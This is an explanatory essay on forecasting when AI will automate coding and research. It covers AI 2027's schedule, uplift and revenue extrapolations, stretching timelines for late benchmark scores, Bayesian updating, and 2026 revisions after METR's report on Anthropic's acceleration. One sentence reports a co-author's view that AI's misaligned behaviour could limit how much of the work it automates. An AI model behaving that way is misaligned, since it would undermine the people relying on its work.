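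The project also tracks the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, or about tenfold a year at ECI's pace. The project expects growth to slow soon, so it assumes that revenue will multiply by 5–7 each year. The forecasters then guess the leading company's annualised revenue when it has just built an Automated Coder. If the right figure is ten times their guess, the milestone comes 14 to 17 months later than forecast. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Lewis nevertheless considers economic measures the least bad, because people care about money for its own sake.

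The forecasters give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, because its threshold is easier to estimate. Their full model puts uplift at 32 times when Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo lowers this to 20, because AI can replace people at coding tasks even if it does them less efficiently. At his assumed pace, uplift takes only three and a half months to rise from 20 to 32.

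### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus 1. If this quantity doubles every d months, the time to the milestone is

months = d × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1)/(uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the milestone falls in May 2028.

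The table changes one input at a time:

| Input changed | New value | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now | 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now | 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now | 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 2 months | 8 | End of April 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
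| Uplift at the milestone | 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift at the milestone | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift at the milestone | 100 | 33 | May 2029 |

The milestone date depends heavily on present uplift, which people could in principle measure today. METR's lowest figure, 1.04, and the Anthropic staff's average, 4, give dates 31 months apart. The gap is large because only the part of uplift above 1 doubles, and at 1.04 that part is just 0.04.

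The evidence for the doubling time is thin and comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt progress was slower. The two surveys are hard to compare because the earlier figure is a median for heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them, which matters most if the bias grew between the surveys.

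The inputs are also linked. Someone who trusts the staff surveys should use both an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which gives May 2027. Combining METR's upper figure of 1.2 with a doubling time of seven months gives June 2030.

Extrapolating uplift also assumes that AI will become able to automate every part of the work. If AI did a share f of the coding instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, uplift would be 1/(1 − f). AI would have to do half the work for an uplift of 2, and 95% for an uplift of 20. If AI could not do the last 10%, uplift could not exceed 10. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the update, thinks that AI's poor judgment or misaligned behaviour could limit uplift in this way.

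A reader of the update made the related objection that a company can dismiss its programmers only if AI works without them, and measuring how much AI speeds them up does not show that it can. The project's full model partly addresses this by estimating the share of coding tasks that AI can do alone, and it allows that share to reach 100%. But the simple calculation has no such step, so the date it gives, May 2028, is when programmers become 20 times as fast.

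### When the measures agree

All three methods gave similar dates for Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently", since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. This makes deliberate tuning unlikely, but the methods share much of their evidence and many assumptions.

The measures follow each other closely. Ho and colleagues found that the formula exp(3.69 × C − 4.58) converts a model's capability, C, into its approximate time horizon in minutes. It gives about four minutes for GPT-4, the same as METR's estimate, and three hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares ECI with another index, built from different benchmarks, and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. This is good evidence that both indices capture something real, but it also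 means that either index adds little information to the other.

The three dating methods overlap even more because they belong to the same model. They all rely on its forecast of effective compute, so if companies build data centres more slowly than expected, all three dates move later. Revenue is a function of ECI, and the forecasters used an ECI trend to adjust the doubling time of uplift. The same people chose all the thresholds. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he settled on his inputs.

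A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each of three methods has a standard error of s, and the correlation between any two methods' errors is ρ, the standard error of their average is s√((1 + 2ρ)/3). Suppose that each date has a standard error of 18 months:

| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the average | Equivalent number of independent methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 months | 3 |
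| 0.5 | 14.7 months | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 16.8 months | 1.15 |

The true correlation between the errors in the predicted dates is unknown, but given the shared model and authors, 0.8 seems more plausible than 0. The 0.95 correlation between the two indices is a different quantity, since it describes how AI models score rather than how far the predicted dates are from the truth.

The project draws simulated futures from each method in proportion to the method's weight, rather than averaging the dates, so the forecast widens when the methods disagree but does not narrow when they agree. Kokotajlo then made his final forecast slightly more confident because the methods agreed. A slight adjustment is reasonable, since combining estimates with a correlation of 0.8 reduces the standard error by only 7%.

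Forecasters can learn more from measures that disagree. Lewis notes that the longest time horizon rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, while the effect of AI on programmers' speed in METR's studies moved only from a 20% slowdown to a speed-up of at most 20%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% time horizons inferred from ECI with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. The inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. These gaps show where a forecast based on tests alone is likely to be wrong, and three methods built on the same trend would not reveal them.

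The shared model can also make all three methods wrong in the same direction. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how fast AI was progressing at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interpreted this as meaning that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three authors' versions, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

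## What a late result says about a timeline

At the end of August 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 10.5 points below AI 2027's target. A forecaster still has to decide what this shortfall means for the milestone's date. One method stretches the whole schedule in proportion to the delay and gives a new date. Another, Bayes' rule, moves probability from timelines under which the result was unlikely to timelines under which it was likely. For this score, the two methods can give answers years apart.

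### Stretching the schedule

The pace multiplier is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed that the scenario predicted. At a pace of 0.5, everything takes twice as long, so

new date = start + (predicted date − start) / pace

The AI Futures Project applies this formula with the year written as a decimal. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, or 2025.25. The group uses the start of 2027 as the scenario's date for Automated Coder, which is 1.75 years later. At a pace of 0.75, those 1.75 years become 2.33 and the milestone moves to mid-2027. At 0.60, they become 2.92 and it moves to early 2028.

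Because the pace is in the denominator, an error in it matters much more when the pace is low. Lowering the pace from 0.65 to 0.60 delays the milestone by less than three months, but lowering it from 0.20 to 0.15 delays the milestone by almost three years.

The formula also assumes that the delay will keep growing in proportion to the time covered. But a delay can be a one-off, and early in a forecast it is hard to tell the difference. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. If the whole scenario is four months late, the milestone moves from January to May 2027. But the rise in valuation was predicted to take about two and a half months and took about six and a half, which is 0.38 times the predicted pace. If that pace continues, the milestone moves to late 2029. The low pace did not last. The group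 graded valuations at 44% of the predicted pace in February 2026, and a few months later Lifland considered them about on trend.

### The February 2026 grading

In its February grading, the AI Futures Project compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what had happened by the end of December. It concluded that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

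The 65% depends on how the group averaged its results. It sorted 15 predictions into categories, such as computing power and revenue, and combined the categories in several ways, which gave between 58% and 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If all seven were exactly on schedule, the other eight averaged 53%.

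The group prefers to average the categories because it is mainly uncertain about how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce, and it can track capability directly. This is a good reason, since computing power helps to cause progress but does not measure it, and seven predictions about it shouldn't outweigh everything else. A similar question came up after the August regrading, which included a measure of public awareness of AI. In the discussion of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a member of the group conceded that this measure was relevant to the scenario's accuracy but perhaps not to its timeline, since public awareness does not change how fast AI improves.

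The choice of average moves the milestone by 11 months, and a single measure, the time horizon, moves it by almost a year depending on which predicted curve the group compares it with:

| Basis for the pace | Pace | New date for a milestone predicted for the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 |
| Overall figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| Categories, highest result | 66% | November 2027 |
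| Individual predictions, mean | 75% | End of July 2027 |
| Individual predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 |
| Time horizon, curve on the original graph | 66% | November 2027 |
| Time horizon, central curve from the model | 104% | December 2026 |

Two figures compare AI's progress with the pace predicted in April 2025, using METR's time-horizon measurements at 80% reliability. AI had moved at 0.66 times the predicted pace when compared with the curve in the graph that the forecasting group published with its forecast, but that graph contained an error. It had moved at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a central curve among those in the same model that lead to a superhuman coder in March 2027. The forecasting group adds that its newer model would have given a figure between these two.

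The models' predictions differ even more for the end of 2026. In a world that keeps pace with AI 2027, the older model predicts an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then, while a curve drawn up with the newer model reaches about a year, which is about 17 times as long if a working year is 2,000 hours. A time horizon of a month would be ahead of the older model's prediction and far behind the newer curve. To measure pace later, a forecaster has to publish the predicted curve along with the date and check that the model actually produces that curve.

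Uplift had a very low grade for a different reason. The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 before METR published its finding that AI slowed experienced developers down, and later said that its estimate of uplift in early 2025 had therefore been too high. Its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario, so progress from that starting value was close to zero, although uplift had risen during the year.

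As an invented example, suppose a forecast starts from an uplift of 1.3 in April and predicts 1.6 by December. It later turns out that uplift was 1.1 in April, and it reaches 1.35 by December. Uplift then rose by 0.05 from the assumed starting value, or 17% of the predicted pace, but by 0.25 from the true one, or 83%. The group's actual grade for uplift was also about 17%.

The group considers this grade arguably too harsh, but still counts the lower level as a real way in which AI was behind schedule. Both points are right, but putting 17% into the formula would be a mistake and would move the milestone to 2035. In the invented example, the forecast rises by 0.1 every three months, so a starting value that was 0.2 too high means that AI was six months behind from the first day. A forecaster should add those six months once and then stretch the schedule using the pace of 83%.

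### SWE-bench Verified on its own

Models had covered 19% of the distance from 72% to 85% by the end of August, according to the group's figures. In logits, they had gained 0.13 out of 0.79, or 16%. If AI progress as a whole were moving at the 19% pace, Automated Coder would arrive in May 2034, and at the 16% pace it would arrive in early 2036. The group called progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow but did not infer these dates from it.

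A check three months later, in November, moves the milestone five years earlier, to May 2029. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% that month, which covers 68% of the distance. A straight line from 72% in April to 85% at the end of August reaches 80.9% after 3.4 months, but models had had eight months to get there. The pace is therefore 3.4 divided by 8, or 43%, rather than 68%.

Much of this instability comes from the starting score of 72%, which was probably the best of several attempts. The table repeats the calculation from 62.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with one attempt per task:

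| Starting score | Date of the check | Pace in points | New date | Pace in logits | New date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | August 2025 | 19% | May 2034 | 16% | Early 2036 |
| 72% | November 2025 | 43% | May 2029 | 39% | September 2029 |
| 62.3% | August 2025 | 54% | July 2028 | 46% | January 2029 |
| 62.3% | November 2025 | 51% | September 2028 | 48% | November 2028 |

Measured from the consistent starting score, the pace is about half in every case, and all four dates fall within seven months of each other. A starting score that is too high distorts the estimate most early on, when models have gained only a few points and the error accounts for most of the apparent shortfall. The estimates in the lower rows may still be too pessimistic, because faulty tasks made the last points before 85% unusually hard to gain.

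Even a stable figure of about 50% measures the pace of progress on only one benchmark. In the same months, OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion. The two results can't both be the pace of AI as a whole, and the formula doesn't show how much weight a forecaster should give each.

### If the pace changes

Every date so far depends on the pace staying the same until the milestone. To see how much this matters, the forecaster can separate the time already lost from the time still to be lost. By the end of 2025, nine months had passed since AI 2027 came out. At a pace of 0.65, AI had covered 5.85 months of the scenario and had 15.15 left before the start of 2027. The arrival date then depends on the pace from January 2026:

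| Pace from January 2026 | Milestone arrives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | July 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 |
| 1 | April 2027 |
| 1.3 | December 2026 |

AI had fallen only about three months behind the timeline. If progress continues at 0.65 times the forecast pace, the milestone will come 11 months late. The other eight months of that delay haven't happened yet and depend entirely on the assumption that AI will keep falling behind at the same rate.

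An obvious worry about this assumption is that AI 2027 predicts acceleration. Its AI systems speed up research once they are good enough, so a small delay in building them might seem to cause a much larger one later. Whether it does depends on what is slow. Let C be the capability of the best AI, and suppose that the scenario's speed of progress depends only on C:

dC/dt = f(C)

In the scenario, capability C grows at a rate f(C), which can rise steeply because more capable AI does more of the research. If real progress is p times as fast as in the scenario at every level of capability, then dC/dt = p × f(C). A constant pace multiplier is then exactly right, because AI passes through the same stages as in the scenario and each takes 1/p times as long, including those in which AI accelerates research.

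The assumption of a constant pace fails if something that drives progress depends on the date rather than on how advanced AI is. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending on data centres at the same rate for many years, so if AI is late, more of the remaining work falls in years when computing power is growing slowly. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects both training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. With these slowdowns included, its newer model has the transition starting about half a year later, in mid-2028, and ending about a year later, in mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will also speed up hardware development, which would shorten the transition.

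A constant multiplier also fails if AI helps with research less than the scenario assumed at the same level of capability. In that case f itself is wrong, and a pace measured before AI was helping much would not reveal the error. The group's *AI Futures Model* of December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, in large part because it assumed smaller research speed-ups before that point. That delay is several times the 11 months that a pace of 65% adds, so a late benchmark score can account for only a small part of the change.

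### Evidence that the pace has changed

Past data don't support a single constant pace either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted unseen data. On three of the four, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line from 2023 onward. Two separate straight lines predicted those three measures best. The paper links the speed-up to reasoning models.

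This suggests that the pace can hold steady for a while and then shift. A forecast based on the pace before such a shift would be badly wrong afterwards, but expecting an early return to the old pace can be wrong too. *METR Time Horizons* raised the possibility that the time horizon would go back to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026, but METR's measurements that November showed no such slowdown.

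A change in pace is hardest to measure just after it begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates of how much its progress accelerated up to Claude Mythos Preview, in points a year on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. If the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points, or 1.86-fold. If it began with Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points, or 4.28-fold. The second estimate is larger because it attributes most of the jump to two months. The same article suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more computing power than the trend would predict, in which case growth could slow once computing power returns to trend. Anthropic may also have optimised for the benchmarks in its own index.

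Evidence of acceleration was stronger by November 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR drew on internal data to estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The assessment covers one company, and outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

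AI 2027 predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. AI progress therefore had to accelerate a good deal just to keep up with the scenario, and doubling its speed would not double the pace multiplier. But Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI was about five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier, they had given uplift one of their lowest grades. The two measures differ, since one covers software research and the other overall progress, but the reversal is a reason not to extrapolate a low grade over several years.

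The 65% figure from February 2026 was a reasonable summary of 2025 but a poor basis for predicting a date. It came from a period when AI contributed little to research, while the date depended on a period when AI was supposed to contribute a lot. Stretching a schedule works best over a few months, or when the scenario expects no change in what drives progress.

### Weighing the result with Bayes' rule

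With Bayes' rule, a forecaster can update on a late score without assuming that it reveals the pace. The forecaster starts with a prior, which is the probability of each possible timeline before the result is known, and estimates how likely the result was under each timeline. The forecaster then multiplies the two numbers for each timeline and rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the updated probabilities.

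Suppose that a forecaster considers three timelines: a fast one, with Automated Coder by the end of 2028, a middle one, with the milestone between 2029 and 2034, and a slow one, with the milestone in 2035 or later. The forecaster then learns that a benchmark score is late. All numbers in this example are illustrative:

| Timeline | Prior | Chance of a late score | Updated probability | Chance of a late score, allowing for quirks | Updated probability |
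|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Slow | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.34 |

For the fast timeline, 0.30 × 0.25 is 0.075. The three products add up to 0.485, so dividing 0.075 by 0.485 shows that the late score roughly halves the probability of the fast timeline, from 0.30 to about 0.15.

The last two columns allow for the benchmark's quirks, such as faulty tasks, a disputed starting score or a company that releases its model a month late. Quirks can make a score late even if AI is progressing fast, or on time even if it is progressing slowly, so the chance of a late score differs less between timelines. With this allowance, the probability of the fast timeline falls only to 0.25. This roughly matches the view of someone who thinks there is a two-in-three chance that quirks, rather than the pace of AI, decided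 whether the score was late.

If the middle timeline's probability is spread evenly over its six years, the forecaster's original median is the end of 2031. The late result delays it by two years, to January 2034, if the score is good evidence, and by eight months, to September 2032, if the score is quirky. The shorter delay is much more plausible for SWE-bench Verified, because the benchmark's ceiling and starting score alone could account for a large part of the miss.

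Under the same assumptions, a score that arrives on time should raise the fast timeline's probability from 0.30 to 0.44, or to 0.35 if the forecaster allows for quirks in the benchmark. A forecaster who would move much closer to the fast timeline after a success but dismiss a failure as a quirk is using different assumptions for the two results. The simplest way to prevent this is to write down the chance of a late score under each timeline before the result comes in.

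### Late by how much?

Counting a score only as "late" or "on time" throws away information. A score of 84% misses a target of 85%, but it fits a fast timeline better than a slow one. Suppose that the fast, middle and slow timelines lead to average scores of 85%, 80% and 76% at the end of August, and that actual scores vary around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ points. The likelihood of a score s under a timeline with average m is then proportional to

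exp(−(s − m)² / (2σ²))

With the same priors as before, the updated probabilities are as follows:

| Score | σ (points) | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 5 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 84% | 10 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 74.5% | 5 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 74.5% | 10 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

A narrow miss raises the probability of the fast timeline, even though the forecast failed. The actual score of 74.5% is strong evidence against the fast timeline if σ is 5, but only moderate evidence if σ is 10. These averages and spreads are also illustrative, but a forecaster who publishes a range with each checkpoint has already largely chosen them.

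A forecaster can add further results by repeating the calculation. If the late score in the simple example is followed by an on-time result on another measure, such as revenue, that is equally good evidence, the probabilities become 0.26, 0.46 and 0.29, close to where they began. If a second coding score is late instead, the fast timeline's probability falls to 0.07. The 0.07 figure is correct only if the two scores are independent once the timeline is known. If the same model set both records and the same weakness held it back, the second score adds little evidence, and the probability should stay near 0.15.

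### Late for the scenario, early for the forecaster

The prior matters as much as the evidence. By the time AI 2027 came out, its scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten suggested thinking of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning the authors gave slower progress about an 80% chance. Most of them should therefore have expected AI to fall behind the scenario eventually.

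Lifland recalls in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, compared with March 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario. If we take that as mid-2030 and assume a constant pace, he should have expected AI to progress at about 37% of the scenario's speed. A pace of 65% was therefore slower than AI 2027 predicted but faster than his own forecast implied, and the stretching method would have moved his date up to early 2028. He could still keep the later date if he expected near-term trends to continue and the obstacles to come afterwards, as his long list of gaps between benchmarks and real work implied. But in that case, most of the slow timelines also predicted decent scores in 2025, so the checkpoint could do little to distinguish them from the fast ones.

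In its February grading, the AI Futures Project guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether AI would start rapidly improving itself in 2027. In Bayesian terms, it expected many of 2026's results to be fairly likely whether or not that happened.

With a simulation, a forecaster can apply the rule without choosing three timelines by hand. The simulation produces thousands of possible futures, the forecaster discards those that do not match the evidence, and the dates in the rest form the new forecast. Lifland and colleagues did this in November 2026, keeping the futures that matched METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. But filtering can only select from the futures that a model produces. Their model had given this much acceleration a very low probability, so the result is also evidence against the model. They therefore looked for possible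 errors in its assumptions as well.

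## How the results of 2026 changed the forecasts

AI eventually reached AI 2027's target on SWE-bench Verified. The earliest report of a score above 85% appears to be Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model scored 93.9%, also above the 88% that the median respondent to the AI Digest survey had forecast for the end of 2025. The previous record, set in November 2025, was about 81%.

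### What the late score was worth

| Target | Due | Delay | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (AI 2027) | End of August 2025 | Just over 7 months | 41% |
| 88% (survey median) | End of December 2025 | Just over 3 months | 79% |

The pace for the survey is measured from late December 2024, the middle of the period in which people answered. The same score gives two very different paces, and AI was less far behind schedule for the higher target. Stretching AI 2027's schedule to match the 41% would move the arrival of Automated Coder to July 2029. Five days before the announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

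The length of the delay also depends on which models count and on whether one interpolates between records. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Models on general release had passed 85% by September 2026 at the latest, a year after the target date. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, less than six months after the target date. A straight line between the November and April records crosses 85% in early January, which gives a delay of four months.

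By April, OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark, and a score of 93.9% requires solving roughly 50 or more of the tasks OpenAI had judged faulty. The score is therefore poor evidence of when AI mastered small bug fixes.

The late success should also have changed a forecaster's timeline very little, because most forecasters expected AI to master such tasks soon. In the earlier example, a forecaster allowed for the benchmark's quirks and, after the miss, gave the fast, middle and slow timelines probabilities of 25%, 41% and 34%. If the chance of passing 85% by April 2026 was 90% under the fast timeline, 85% under the middle one and 75% under the slow one, the late success raises the fast timeline's probability from 25% to 27%.

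### Three revisions

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward three times in 2026:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The group's December 2025 model |
| April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, Claude Opus 4.6, revenue |
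| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift, revenue, time horizons, a regrading of AI 2027 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The group did not list SWE-bench Verified among its reasons in April or August, and in November it named METR's report as the biggest single influence.

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because it is about a Superhuman AI Researcher, which should normally come after Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. Kokotajlo's August median for it was about the end of 2028, so his forecast moved by a year or more. Lifland had not expected even Automated Coder until January 2030, so his moved by at least two years.

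### April: faster time horizons

The April revision relied mostly on METR's time horizon. METR had published a new version of its task set in January, and recent models had continued the fast growth seen since 2024. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year, because he was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

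A simple extrapolation shows how much the faster doubling and the lower threshold would each shorten a forecast. The longest 80% time horizon in April was about 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three years from there takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. Reaching one year at the new rate takes 10.4 doublings, or about 42 months. The faster doubling accounts for 18 of the 24 months saved, and the lower threshold for the other six. Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half, probably because his model already included faster growth in the future.

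Claude Opus 4.6 counted twice in this revision, once as a point on the trend and once as a reason to lower the threshold. This double use is justified only if the model was more useful than its time horizon suggested. The evidence for the trend was also weakest for long tasks, which mattered most. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26.

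The group also gave some weight to commercial success. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release.

### August: a regrading worth one month

In August, the group regraded AI 2027 and put AI's pace at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's, up from 65% in February. The two figures cover different predictions, because the August grade left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Removing SWE-bench Verified, which had a very low grade, probably raised the average, while removing computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, probably lowered it.

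If the two figures are comparable, they imply that AI progressed faster in 2026 than either figure shows. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI covered 5.9 months of the scenario in the nine months to December 2025. At 75%, the figure Kokotajlo used in August, it covered 12.4 months of the scenario in 16.5 months. The difference is 6.5 months of the scenario in the first seven and a half months of 2026, a pace of 87%. At that pace, AI was still falling behind the scenario, but much more slowly than in 2025. The 70–90% range implies a 2026 pace between 76% and 120%, so AI may have been catching up.

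The regrading moved Kokotajlo's forecast earlier by just one month. The rest of the shift came from the group's model, which now used uplift and revenue as well as time horizons.

The group thought the story's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", matched events very well. The mid-2026 chapter, in which the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects, looked more like a wrong prediction.

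The revenue evidence was strong, but easy to misread as an acceleration. One of the graders noted in a discussion on Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue had overtaken the prediction, after being at 80% of it in the earlier grading. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He explains that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. If Anthropic starts with 20% of revenue and grows tenfold a year while OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

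The three authors interpreted this evidence very differently. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives their ranges for Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland predicted a later date than the model did, to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. He had done the same with the model behind AI 2027, and felt he had turned out to be right. Halstead thought the model was too confident and put the chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, instead of the model's 70%.

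### METR's report on Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the investigation. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

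The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR gives several estimates of the change in pace. The last column shows the part due to AI if AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, calculated on a logarithmic scale:

| Basis | Pace compared with before | Part due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's index, lowest alternative | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
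| Anthropic's index, highest alternative | 2.9 times | 2.3 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.7 times |

The last row matches the speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred, which was far higher than they had expected. The figure for all developers would have been much less surprising. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose views Kokotajlo takes seriously, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3.

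METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The baseline also matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores rose 90% faster from April 2024, so METR compared Anthropic with a period when the industry was already progressing quickly. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic may have progressed relatively slowly before late 2025.

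Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. Scores from public models alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Mowshowitz points out that the models Anthropic has since released to its staff rule out this explanation. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

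### Why a doubling is a large effect

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if algorithms normally contribute half of progress, they must improve three times as fast. If they contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
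2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × experiments). With a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, labour must increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

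Anthropic's staff reported about 12 times, surprisingly close to the calculated result. But Brinsa explains that their figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The calculation is also sensitive to its starting value. If AI had made overall progress only 1.3 times as fast and algorithms contributed half of it, algorithms would have to improve 1.6 times as fast, which takes only about 2.6 times as much labour.

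### From METR's estimate to 2027

Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate and other recent data to date the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
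| Extend the growth in uplift for each point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulated futures that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The simple extrapolations are conservative because they don't allow for AI speeding up its own development any further. The simulated futures do, and their median is only three months away. Requiring the simulations to also have a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave a later date.

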